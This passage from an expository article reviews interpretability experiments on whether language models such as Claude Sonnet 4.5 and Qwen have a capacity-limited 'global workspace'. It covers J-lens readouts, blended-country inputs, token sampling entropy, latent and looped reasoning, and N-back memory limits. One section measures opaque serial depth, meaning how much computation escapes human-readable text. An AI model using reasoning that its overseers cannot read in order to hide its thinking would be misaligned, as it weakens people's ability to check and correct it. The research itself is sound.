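Part of the case for a distinct middle band comes from comparing the arrangement of J-lens vectors across layers. In Sonnet 4.5, this comparison shows three fairly clear blocks of layers. Hoel cites another researcher who used Anthropic's code to analyze open-weight models and found no such sharp division, though Hoel cautions that this was not an exact replication. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some models change more gradually, and that sampling only some of the layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. Gradual boundaries would make it harder to say where a workspace begins and ends, but a model could still have a small set of widely used concepts.

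Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B with two junior researchers and reports the results in the external commentary. Reproducing the method took few resources because they computed the lens from only 25 texts, and Anthropic's own tests suggest that ten are nearly enough.

| Experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B | Result |
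|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model reports | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Similarity between layers | Four or five less distinct bands |
| Reading and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the middle step |
| Planning a rhyme, and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

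Nanda thinks the last failures may be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. The two-step questions may also have been too easy. If the model represents "Paris" as roughly "France" plus a general direction for capital cities, changing one partly changes the other, and the question has no real middle step. He is still convinced that models have an internal space for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives useful but imperfect access to it. He is less sure about the more detailed claims about its structure, which may not hold in other models.

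The Qwen experiments also revealed concepts that the lens might have missed in a model with a different vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one meaning "what does this mean". That token appeared in the readout after puns, lines of poetry and other ambiguous sentences, and steering the model away from this and similar tokens made it less likely to recognise the wordplay or keep to a rhyme. A model without such a token could be in the same state without it appearing in the readout, so counts from models with different vocabularies are not directly comparable. The experiments Nanda reports do not include the count of active directions or the word lists, so they cannot be used to check Anthropic's figures for capacity.

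## Sharp selection and interference in the middle layers

The count of about 25 active word directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is evidence that capacity is limited, but not that the directions compete or that selection is sharp. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes two experiments on these last two questions. In one, the model is given a word that is partly one country and partly another, and in the other, it has to keep track of two things at once.

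### Half one country, half another

A researcher can blend two tokens by averaging their rows in the embedding table. For countries A and B, with rows e_A and e_B, Gurnee and colleagues used

input = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

in place of the country's name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". At α = 0 the model receives B, at α = 1 it receives A, and in between it receives a mixture that no real text contains. They combined 16 pairs of countries with 40 sentences, raised α from 0 to 1 each time, and recorded the residual stream at the blended word in every layer.

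Their main measure does not use the J-lens. It takes the activations for pure B and pure A in the same sentence and layer, draws a line between them, and finds how far along that line the mixture's activation lies:

share(α) = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

If the two pure activations are 10 units apart and the mixture lies 3 units from B on the line between them, its share is 0.3. In the early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α. From about 38% of the way up the network, it stayed close to 0 or 1 for most mixtures and switched from one to the other at a threshold.

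The share doesn't measure movement away from the line, so an activation with a share of 0.9 might also have drifted towards a third country. The J-lens readout partly makes up for this. A few layers in, the countries' names ranked highly for pure inputs but not for ambiguous ones. By 38% of depth, at least one of the two names ranked highly even for the most ambiguous mixtures.

Gurnee and colleagues measured sharpness by the transition width, the change in α that takes the share from 10% to 90%. A strictly proportional response has a width of 0.8, and a perfect switch has a width of 0. The width fell steeply between about 21% and 42% of the model's depth, both along the two countries' J-lens directions and in what remained after the researchers removed the top 16 J-lens vectors. Along the J-lens directions, the transition was somewhat narrower and reached its minimum width earlier in the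 model.

Sharpening inside the J-space could cause the later sharpening outside it. Dehaene and Naccache say that ignition in the brain also amplifies the circuits that first extracted the information. But the whole activation might instead sharpen for reasons unrelated to a workspace. J-lens directions would then show the change first because they track what the model is disposed to say, and words are discrete. Researchers could test this by holding the J-space part at its mixed value while the computation continues. If the rest of the activation still sharpened at the same depth, the J-space would not be the cause.

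### Two peaks without any noise

Averages can hide sharp selection, so for each pair Gurnee and colleagues found the value of α where the average share was most evenly balanced and looked at the individual results. In early layers, these results clustered around 0.5. About halfway up the network, results for the J-space part formed two clusters, near 0 and near 1, while many results for the remainder still fell in between. By the middle of the band, both parts had two clusters, though the J-space clusters were more distinct.

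This resembles what neuroscientists see when they repeat a stimulus at the threshold of perception, but there the variation comes from the brain, whose response to the same faint sound differs from trial to trial. A frozen language model has no such variability of its own, as van Rooyen (2026) points out in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, so any variation has to come from the stimuli. In the country experiment, it can come from differences between the sentences. If one sentence switches from B to A at α = 0.45 and another at 0.55, then at 0.5 the first is already mostly A and the second is still mostly B.

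The table shows how this alone can produce two clusters, assuming that the sentences' thresholds follow a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and that every sentence responds in the same graded way around its own threshold.

| Transition width of each sentence | Sentences with a share between 10% and 90% at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | practically all |
| 0.2 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 38% |
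| 0.05 | 20% |

If all the sentences had the same threshold, they would form a single cluster at 0.5, no matter how narrow the transition was. The two peaks therefore add little information beyond the transition width.

Van Rooyen measured how much such differences can distort the results of a related test, which neuroscientists developed to decide whether brain responses come in two states. The test's original models wrongly indicated two states in 989 of 12,000 simulated datasets that varied smoothly. In the setting with the widest spread of thresholds, they did so in 651 of 1,000. A version adapted for language models produced no such false positives and correctly indicated two states in 599 of 600 datasets that had them, though all 600 were easy cases. Van Rooyen has not yet reported results from a real model, and these error rates do not apply to the country experiment, which used a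 different method.

The transition width is better evidence because Gurnee and colleagues measured it within one sentence at a time. The width cannot be exactly zero because, apart from hard choices such as which experts to run, a forward pass changes continuously with its input. The share therefore has to pass through every value between 0 and 1 as α rises. Recurrent loops in the brain can keep pushing a nearly balanced state towards one side, but a transformer has only its remaining layers to do this.

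### Sharp boundaries and ordinary categories

Similar switches appear in experiments that don't refer to a workspace. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two prompts that differed in their last word and recorded the activation at that word after the first layer. They then moved from one activation to the other in small steps and measured how much the network's final activation changed.

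For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that activation space contains stable regions, where small changes make little difference, and that prompts with similar continuations tend to share a region.

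They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models. In models with random weights the response was close to a straight line, and it became more abrupt as training went on. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

Janiak and colleagues mostly altered activations after the first layer and measured the effect after the last. Their results show that trained networks turn gradual changes into abrupt ones somewhere between those points, but not that this happens when information enters a shared store. Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless cite the work as a parallel to ignition and describe it as a finding about middle layers.

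The country experiment still has a simpler explanation, which is that any network trained to tell things apart will sharpen the difference between them. A network that reads handwritten digits has to label an ambiguous digit a 3 or an 8, and its later layers will probably lean more clearly one way than its earlier ones. That would not show that the 3 and the 8 had competed for scarce space. Training has likewise taught a language model what tends to follow "France" and what tends to follow "China", but not what follows a country halfway between. A small effect in each layer would be enough to produce a sharp switch. If every layer made the switch 20% steeper, 15 layers would make it about 15 times steeper and reduce a width of 0.8 to about 0.05.

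This explanation accounts for most of the experiment's findings, including the sharpening outside the J-space. It explains less well why the J-space sharpened first, although the J-lens's bias towards words could also produce that. The two countries also conflict, because the word can only name one of them, whereas workspace theory predicts competition even between contents that don't conflict.

### Two silent tasks

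The second experiment used two contents that can be present together. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a fixed sentence while concentrating on two other things. Some prompts named two unrelated concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals. Others named one concept and a calculation to do silently, 3² − 2. The researchers then applied the J-lens to each copied token.

When there were two concepts, words for both could appear at the same token. In one example, citrus and farm-animal words alternated down the readout at the fragment "ook", and neither appeared at "on". When there was one concept and a sum, the citrus words appeared at "ook" and the answer to the sum appeared at "on".

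To measure this, the researchers took the tokens where one task's content was among the top ten words and counted how often the other task's content was also there. Some overlap would happen by chance, and certain tokens in the sentence might attract any kind of extra content, so for comparison they took the second task's content from a separate run in which the model had only that task.

| Pair of tasks | Overlap when done together | Overlap expected if independent |
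|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a computed answer | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the two concepts had effectively no influence on each other, whereas the concept and the answer rarely shared a token. This separation had only a modest effect overall, because each could still appear at other tokens. The effect was largest for the sum, whose answer reached the top five somewhere in the response in 95% of trials when the model had only the sum to do, and in 72% when it also had a concept to hold. These figures describe the J-lens readout, since the model never had to state the answer.

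This experiment is more relevant to competition than the country experiment, because thinking about oranges doesn't contradict the number seven. But as with the word lists, the ranking may exaggerate the conflict. Citrus fruits can fill several places on the list with "orange", "lemon", "lime" and "fruit", and they still count as present if some of those words drop out. The answer has only a few forms, such as "7" and "seven", so other words can push it off the list more easily. Comparing the scores directly would show whether one topic weakens the other.

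Adding a second concept caused almost no interference, so the number of instructions does not seem to explain the interference between a sum and a concept. Working out 3² − 2 takes several steps, and the J-space holds the 9 before it holds the 7. The interference may therefore involve computing rather than storing. That would fit the psychological refractory period in humans, which researchers attribute to a limit on decisions. But the closest equivalent would be doing two sums at once, and this experiment paired a sum only with a concept.

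A transformer also can't slow down as a person does, because every token gets the same number of layers. Interference could still delay an answer by some number of tokens. Researchers could introduce the second sum at different points in the copied sentence and record how many tokens later each answer appeared. If the model could only work on one sum at a time, introducing the second a token earlier, while the first was still unfinished, should not make its answer appear any sooner.

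### Whether this amounts to ignition

Dehaene and Naccache wrote their commentary while Anthropic was still adding experiments, partly in response to their questions. They originally judged that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They accepted that the J-space had limited capacity but saw no proof that contents enter it abruptly and in competition with each other. They explain that a content in the workspace can be more or less intense, but its presence should be all-or-none and should depend on whether other contents have already filled the available capacity.

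They later added notes on the country mixtures and the paired tasks. They say that the J-space moves quickly to an all-or-none representation of one possibility, and that performance on the sum drops moderately. They write that together the findings "point to a capacity-limited system", but they consider it unclear whether its limits resemble those of the human workspace. A capacity limit is a reasonable reading of the paired tasks. The country mixtures support it less, since a network with unlimited capacity could produce the same switch.

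The experiment they call decisive would show a model an image at different levels of contrast. If ignition occurs, the image's content should appear in the J-space abruptly at some contrast, while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. When two countries are blended, one fades in as the other fades out, so the model always has a strong candidate, whereas a faint image might not enter the J-space at all. A text version could blend a country's row with the average row of the vocabulary to test whether the country's name appears suddenly or gradually.

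Dehaene and Naccache also suggest presenting images exactly at threshold and looking for two groups of results across runs. Because a frozen model responds identically to identical inputs, researchers would have to add noise to the image or use many different images. They would then need to measure each image's threshold, or they might mistake a spread of thresholds for ignition.

In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) did weaken the input, by masking or corrupting part of the text, but measured a different kind of abruptness. At each level of corruption, Rahbar trained simple classifiers on every layer of 12 small models and fitted a curve to how the classifiers' accuracy rose with depth. The curves' steepness averaged 130 in ordinary transformers and 69 in two Mamba models, which do not use attention. Randomly shuffling the labels reduced the steepness from 113 to 12 across 11 of the models,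 so the curves reflect real information in the activations.

However, a steep rise over depth shows only that most of the increase in readability happens in a few layers. The rise could be steep even if the result varied smoothly with input strength. Nearly a quarter of the fits also hit the maximum allowed steepness of 300, mostly where the text was so corrupted that the classifiers were close to guessing. Rahbar had predicted that stronger inputs would give steeper curves, as workspace theory seemed to imply, but did not find this consistently. Two other predictions, about model size and training, also failed in their stated form. The results are weak evidence for ignition, and Rahbar acknowledges that depth is an imperfect substitute for processing time.

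### Ambiguous and crowded pictures

Some pictures are naturally ambiguous, so researchers can use them instead of constructing inputs that a model would never encounter. The duck-rabbit drawing, for example, looks like a duck or a rabbit but rarely both at once. In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) studied such images in LLaVA-1.6-7B, in which a vision encoder passes its results to a language model. Features for both readings were active in the vision encoder for 50 of 69 images.

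That figure is less impressive than it sounds. Agate counted a reading as active if its features exceeded their median level on pictures of the other reading, so by definition the rabbit reading would count as active in about half of ordinary duck pictures. The results for the duck-rabbits are more convincing, because all 12 had both sets of features active, while 92% of the baseline captions mentioned only a duck. Strengthening the rabbit features in the vision encoder produced rabbit captions for a third of the duck-rabbits.

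The model could also describe an image without choosing a reading. All 40 of its captions for a wireframe cube that can be seen from above or below said "a wireframe drawing of a cube" or something similar. When Agate asked which of the two views it was, the answers split almost evenly. For ten images the model had described neutrally, it always chose a reading when the question offered two. The choice therefore depended on the question and came after the vision encoder, but captions cannot show whether it happened in the middle layers. The even split might have arisen at the output, if the model gave both answers similar probabilities and the software drew one at random.

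Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, applied a version of the J-lens adapted for images to the language part of a similar model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They chose 100 photographs with three visible objects each and asked about every object without naming it, for example by its colour or position. A layer passed for a photograph only if the requested object ranked above the other two for all three questions. A layer where the same object always ranked first would fail, and one where the order was random would pass about 4% of the time.

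The pass rate was close to zero in the early layers of the language part. It rose sharply in the band that Huang and Wang identify as a possible workspace, and rose much less when they replaced the photograph with a plain grey image. In one example, the model named a cup both when they asked for it directly and when they told it to ignore the book and name the other object, but "book" was much less readable in the second case.

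These results are harder to explain as categorisation, because all three objects are in the photograph and the question determines which one ranks first. In a separate training experiment, objects became readable before the model could reliably select between them, so it apparently learned to recognise objects first. The results are good evidence for control by current goals, but weaker evidence for a limited store, since an object can rank first without excluding the others. For example, when Huang and Wang asked about the distant part of a scene with a dog in the foreground, both "cat" and "tree" became more readable.

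### Telling a contest from a category

Giving the model an unrelated task that occupies the J-space would help separate the two explanations. Suppose a country name usually appears in the readout once it makes up 40% of the blended input. If contents compete for access, the name should need a larger share, perhaps 60%, while the model is also working out a sum. If the layers are simply recognising the word, the threshold should stay about the same. Researchers would also have to measure whether early layers still registered the name as well as they do without the sum, to check that the sum had not impaired the model's reading of the input in general.

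The test suggested earlier for Google and Apple, which asks separate copies of the model for different facts, would also work with the country mixtures. If the capital switched at α = 0.45 and the language at 0.60, the boundary would depend on the question. If both switched at the same α, that would fit entry to a shared store better, although the model could also produce this result by recognising the word once, before using it to answer any of the questions.

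Abrupt switching could also be tested on information that the model uses but cannot report. Sonnet 4.5 tracks line length, but numbers appear in the J-space only when someone asks. If its internal estimate of line length also jumped between values as the input changed gradually, abrupt switching would be a general property of the network. If the estimate stayed graded until the question brought a number into the J-space, the switching would be more closely tied to access.

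### What lets a content in

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified the components that cause a representation to enter the J-space. They know that the task affects what enters, and they suspect something like attentional selection. The attention heads that relay J-space contents between positions do not explain how representations enter, because they mostly pass on what is already there.

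The weights offer only limited evidence. The researchers compared MLP neurons with sparse autoencoder features, which they grouped by how closely the features matched the J-space. In the early part of the band, up to 42% of neurons had input weights that best matched the group closest to the J-space, against 6% for the most distant group. Output weights showed this preference most strongly in the late part of the band. Many neurons therefore seem able to read J-space contents as soon as these appear, while writing is more common near the output. This gives no obvious sign of a gate at the lower edge of the band, though a few neurons or heads could act as one without changing the totals much.

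The line-length task would be a convenient way to look for the mechanism. Researchers could give the model the same text with and without the question about length, then copy one component's output at a time from the first run into the second. Any component that made the number appear without the question would be a candidate for the mechanism.

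## The single sampled token

At the end of each step, the software samples one token from the vocabulary and discards the others. This is the clearest case of a single winner in the system, because sharp selection is hard to establish inside the transformer. Whether the sampled token is the kind of winner that workspace theory describes depends on what the alternatives are and on what other information later steps can use.

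### Scores, temperature and the draw

As in attention, dividing the output scores by a higher temperature before the softmax makes the probabilities more even. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" only three candidate tokens matter, with scores of 4 for "are", 3 for "were" and 1 for "is".

| Temperature | "are" | "were" | "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
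| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |

Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score, and sampling approaches this behaviour as the temperature approaches zero. At higher temperatures, the token is drawn at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. At temperature 1, "is" is drawn about once in 28 samples, even though the model gives a plural verb a clearly higher probability.

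In the neuronal version of the theory, the winning content inhibits its rivals. In token sampling, an unlikely token can win without inhibiting anything, because the outcome depends on a random number generator outside the network. The winning token's probability also has no effect on the embedding that enters the next step. The embedding row for "are" contains the same 4,096 numbers whether "are" had a probability of 55% or 88%. The selection is therefore all-or-none by design, and is not evidence of how the network itself handles rival contents.

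### Seventeen bits and 73,728 numbers

If all 151,936 vocabulary entries were equally likely, learning which one the software had drawn would provide log₂(151,936), or about 17.2 bits of information. Real probabilities are much less even. The average information from a draw, for someone who already knows the probability p(i) of each token i, is the entropy:

H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

For the three verbs at temperature 1, this is about 1 bit.

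Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while working on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. At temperature 1, just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, 0.672 is about 0.97 bits, so roughly four draws in five each provided less than one bit on average. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) similarly found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.

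The key-value cache stores 73,728 numbers per position. At two bytes per number, that is about 1.18 million bits, nearly 69,000 times the most that one token can carry. The cache may contain less distinct or useful information than its storage size allows.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue that the cache adds no information, because the model can recompute it exactly from the text. On their view, only the tokens persist between steps. They compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while they solve a problem at a whiteboard. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word.

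They are right that the text and the model's weights determine everything in the cache. But workspace theory is about which contents other processes can use. The person in the whiteboard comparison has to work everything out again from the words within ten seconds, whereas a transformer's later positions can directly read the intermediate results from every earlier position, whether the software stored those results or has just recomputed them. For example, if the model samples "is", the information that "keys" is plural remains in the cache, where later steps can still use it.

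Internal states may also contain information about a path the model does not take. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models had to find a path in puzzles with two correct paths and one decoy. Before the model produced its answer, its internal states contained more information about the correct path it did not choose than about the decoy. *Before the Choice* (2026) cautions that such a signal could have several sources. The model might have worked out where the other path led, or it might only have represented the layout of the puzzle. The decoder that researchers use to read the states might also have learned to reconstruct the path on its own. The finding suggests that information about an unchosen option can remain after the choice, but it does not prove that the model considered both paths.

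### What only the token carries

The cache at "cabinet" does not record which candidate the software drew, because the draw happens after the last layer has finished. It also lacks the last layer's contribution, because that layer's keys and values come from the stream before the layer changes it. The draw and the last layer's contribution reach later steps only through the sampled token.

The token is also the only route from high layers back to low ones. Suppose a model has to add 17 and 25 and then halve the result. If it computes 42 in layer 30 but does its halving in layer 15, it has to write "42" before it can start halving. That token may have almost no entropy, because 42 is the only plausible continuation, but the model still needs it. A token's entropy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness.

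A single pass through Qwen3-8B can chain at most 36 layers of computation, but writing 1,000 tokens allows a chain of up to 36,000. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of simple operations that does not pass through something people can read, such as a written token. For Google's Gemma 3 models, this depth is at most 4,490 operations in the smallest version analysed and 11,662 in the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight operations in the smallest model. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure and finds that it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent open-weight models.

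Opaque serial depth can change greatly in a different design. DiffusionGemma produces text by refining it over repeated steps. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the upper bound on its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if people cannot interpret what passes between the steps, but only 1.1 times if they can.

### A limit on the output probabilities

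The output layer has a separate limit, because it computes all its scores from a much shorter vector. Suppose the final vector has only two numbers, a and b, and the vocabulary has four tokens, with scores of a, b, −a and −b. Any of the four can have the highest score, but the model cannot make the first and third tokens equally likely while making the other two unlikely. The first and third scores are equal only when a is 0, and then either b or −b is at least 0, so one of the other two tokens is at least as likely as the first and third.

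Qwen3-8B computes 151,936 scores from 4,096 numbers, so it also cannot produce every combination of probabilities. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) showed that a model with this kind of output layer must get some probabilities wrong if natural language varies in more independent ways than the vector's width allows. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) states that the table of log-probabilities across contexts has a rank of at most the width plus one, or 4,097 for Qwen3-8B. In theory, this limit does not affect greedy decoding, since any token can still have the highest probability. The same paper therefore examines how the output layer affects training, and describes the layer as a bottleneck for the learning signal.

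This limit restricts which combinations of probabilities the model can produce, not how many candidates receive a score. It would apply even if the software never sampled a token.

### How much work the written words do

Models can store intermediate results in the text they write. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, removing Sonnet 4.5's most active J-space directions hurt performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold what the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

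The method may account for part of this difference, because the researchers did not remove the directions for tokens the model was about to output. The direction for "42" therefore stays when the model is about to write "42" as a step, but it can be removed when the model answers directly and needs 42 only as an unwritten step. Writing out the steps also divides the problem into easier parts. These explanations are compatible with the researchers' own, but they make the result weaker evidence that text can replace the J-space in general.

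Some sampled tokens affect the reasoning more than others. Wang and colleagues found that high-entropy tokens were often words such as "however", "because" and "suppose", which connect one part of an argument to the next. Low-entropy tokens tended to finish a word or a phrase. The researchers changed the temperature separately for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and for the rest. Lowering it for the high-entropy tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it for the others. Raising it for the low-entropy tokens could make the model write nonsense.

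They also used reinforcement learning to train models on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Qwen3-8B did about as well as when it was trained on all tokens, and Qwen3-32B scored 11 points higher on AIME 2025. Which token is sampled seems to affect the direction of the reasoning at a minority of positions, while at most positions the token is nearly certain before it is sampled.

### Reasoning without drawing a token

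Some newer models don't sample tokens during reasoning, so they can be used to test whether a single winner is necessary. In Coconut, an early method, the model feeds its final internal vector back into the first layer in place of a token. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out that this vector can in principle represent several possible next steps, because the model never has to choose one word. With the dimensions of Qwen3-8B, the vector would take up 65,536 bits, about 3,800 times the maximum for a token.

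Another approach, soft thinking, feeds back a blend of the most likely tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. *ThinkRouter* (2026) describes this as a way to keep several reasoning paths open, whereas ordinary sampling commits to one. But *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) found that models given such blends relied mainly on the most likely token in each, and that their reasoning resembled greedy decoding more closely than ordinary sampled reasoning did. Similarly, Sonnet 4.5's middle layers resolved the blended countries in favour of one or the other. The soft thinking result is better evidence of selection within the network than ordinary sampling is, because the network relies mainly on one candidate even when the software has kept the others.

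Training can make models better at reasoning without tokens. In *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) replaced the output layer during reasoning with a small component that produces the next input vector directly. In models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, this raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct.

Looped models instead run the same block of layers several times. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) compares this approach with written reasoning and three earlier methods that reason in vectors.

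| Method | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 68.4% |
| Looped model | 68.1% |
| KaVa | 60.0% |
| CODI | 55.9% |
| PCCoT | 47.6% |

The looped model spent 141 milliseconds on reasoning, compared with 964 for the version that wrote its reasoning out. It did slightly better on one set of unfamiliar problems (73.4% against 71.9%) and slightly worse on a harder set (16.3% against 18.3%). In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026), another method reached 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning at 3.9 times the speed. Loops can also reduce the number of parameters a model needs. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a looped model came close to an ordinary model with 3.9 billion parameters while using 37% as many parameters and the same amount of computation per answer, although it took 1.4 times as much computation to train.

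A model can therefore reason through school mathematics without sampling tokens, at least when its designers train it to. But passing on continuous vectors instead, through a channel thousands of times wider, has improved speed more than accuracy. This may be because each token has a fixed embedding, so sampling removes small errors in the final vector unless they change which token the software picks, while continuous vectors have no such correction. *Bridging the Gap* cites earlier work that attributes Coconut's failure in larger models to its vectors becoming too similar.

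Written reasoning can also add to the gains from looping. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes a programming model that loops through its layers one extra time. Combining the loop with written reasoning improved results by more than the sum of their separate gains. The researchers think that writing divides a problem into steps while the loop refines the representation behind each step. If so, additional computation inside the network does not fully replace what the token does.

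### Words and the contents behind them

Considered only as a competition between words, the draw meets the first three of the five tests by design. One word gets through, its selection excludes all the others, and it enters at full strength. Current goals also influence the result by changing the scores. For example, an instruction to write in the past tense would raise the score of "were". But the draw is random, so it can still pick a word that does not suit the task.

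The sampled token is only partly like a broadcast. It reaches every layer at the next position, and later positions can read what those layers compute from it. It is also the only way for results from the higher layers to get back to the first ones. But when a word isn't sampled, the information that supported it is still available to other processes. If "are" is sampled instead of "were", for example, information about the plural subject that supported both words is still in the cache.

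This example also shows why candidate words are usually the wrong units for analysing competition. "Are" and "were" compete for the same place, but both mark the subject as plural. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) notes that positions where the model's probability is split between forms such as "company" and "company's" can have high entropy without being important decisions. It therefore recommends replacing the token, letting the model continue and checking whether the reasoning changes.

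*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens helped plan the reasoning, and that most reflected differences in phrasing. Since it counted the top 30% of tokens as high-entropy, fewer than 3% of all tokens were both high-entropy and part of the planning. Some draws therefore do choose between ideas, such as whether to continue an argument or question it. The exact share is uncertain because researchers disagree about what high entropy means and have studied it almost entirely in mathematics, according to *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

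A written word may not mean the same thing to the model as to a reader. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 but adds 10 to each number before writing it down. If it subtracts 10 whenever it reads a number back, it can continue correctly, although the written sequence is wrong. They argue that a model's reasoning text could similarly carry information to the next step without having its usual meaning, and that it need not record every intermediate result.

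Contents can also affect a model's behaviour before it writes them. When Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "night", the J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. The model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light" in the J-space, the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light". The planned rhyme therefore influenced the choice of other words before the software sampled it. This kind of planning did not replicate in Qwen 3.6 27B.

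## Capacity limits in what models can do

If a transformer had a limited-capacity workspace like the one in workspace theory, it should do worse when a task requires tracking several things at once. Researchers have looked for such limits with memory tests borrowed from psychology and with pictures of many objects. However, a low score alone is not enough to identify the cause, because attention may be spread over too many positions, the representations of different items may overlap, or the model may never have learned to do the task.

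### Matching a letter to an earlier one

In the N-back task, people see a stream of letters and say whether each one matches the letter N steps earlier. In 2-back, the last letter of "t, k, t" is a match. People get much worse as N grows, and they often make mistakes on lures, which match a letter at a nearby but wrong distance. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) gave the task to language models. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), the study found a limit in GPT-3.5 that closely resembled the human one, and rewording the instructions did not remove it.

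This limit is surprising because a stream of 24 letters easily fits in a model's context. In *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang (2024) investigated whether attention was the cause. For each N, they trained 50 small transformers with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. As N grew, accuracy fell and the attention weights became more spread out, as measured by their entropy. They concluded that this spreading might cause the limit. But most of their versions with a second layer or more heads scored over 95% at every N.

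Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, explains why a single layer is a special case. Such a model averages the values of the letters it attends to and computes a score from the average. Suppose it always gives weight a to the current letter and weight b to the earlier one:

score(t, k) = a · s(t) + b · s(k)

Therefore, score(t, t) + score(k, k) = score(t, k) + score(k, t), so the two matches cannot both score higher than both mismatches. The model can detect a match only by attending differently when the letters are the same. With a second layer, it can first copy the earlier letter to the current position and then compare the two. Two-layer models that Gong trained with suitable position codes showed no decline as N grew.

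Gong also tested 15 pretrained models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The prompt contained three solved examples and the correct answers to all earlier letters. Gong measured performance with d′, the distance between a model's responses to matches and to non-matches in units of their spread, where 0 is chance. The median d′ fell from 2.57 in 1-back to 0.91 in 4-back. In 2-back, the models typically accepted 79% of the nearest lures as matches, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

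The models' failures to detect true matches arose at more than one stage. Even on these misses, their most important heads usually attended to the right letter, and attended elsewhere on only 16% of misses in 2-back and 7–8% in 3-back and 4-back. The heads' output already favoured the wrong answer on roughly half of the misses. On about a third, it favoured the right answer, but later layers lost it.

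Lures drew attention away from the target because these heads search for the current letter. But the models' activations contained the information needed to reject the lures. A simple classifier could use them to separate lures from matches almost perfectly, and it recognised 95% of the 2-back lures that the models had wrongly accepted. Gong then changed the models' activations to find out what would improve their performance.

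| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the letter identity of every earlier letter except the target | +0.60 |
| Remove a random set of directions of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter identity | −1.54 |

Interference between the letters' contents explains much more of the limit than imprecise attention does. With the other letters weakened, Qwen2.5-14B scored higher in 3-back (3.38) than it normally did in 2-back (2.42). Weakening them requires knowing which letter is the target, so it is not a practical remedy.

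The more likely problem is that the model represents a "t" in much the same directions wherever it appears in the text. Once several heads have brought different letters to one position, later layers cannot easily recover where each letter came from. A lack of room in the residual stream is an unlikely explanation, since the identities of 20 letters take up only 19 dimensions.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, had already found overlapping representations in a range of pretrained models. A two-layer transformer trained on such tasks could solve them perfectly, so the architecture does not impose the limit. Training on ordinary text seems to produce a general method that lets the letters interfere with one another. Some low scores may have a simpler cause, since *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to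 Them?* (2024) attributes part of the gap between models to how well they understood the task and kept to it.

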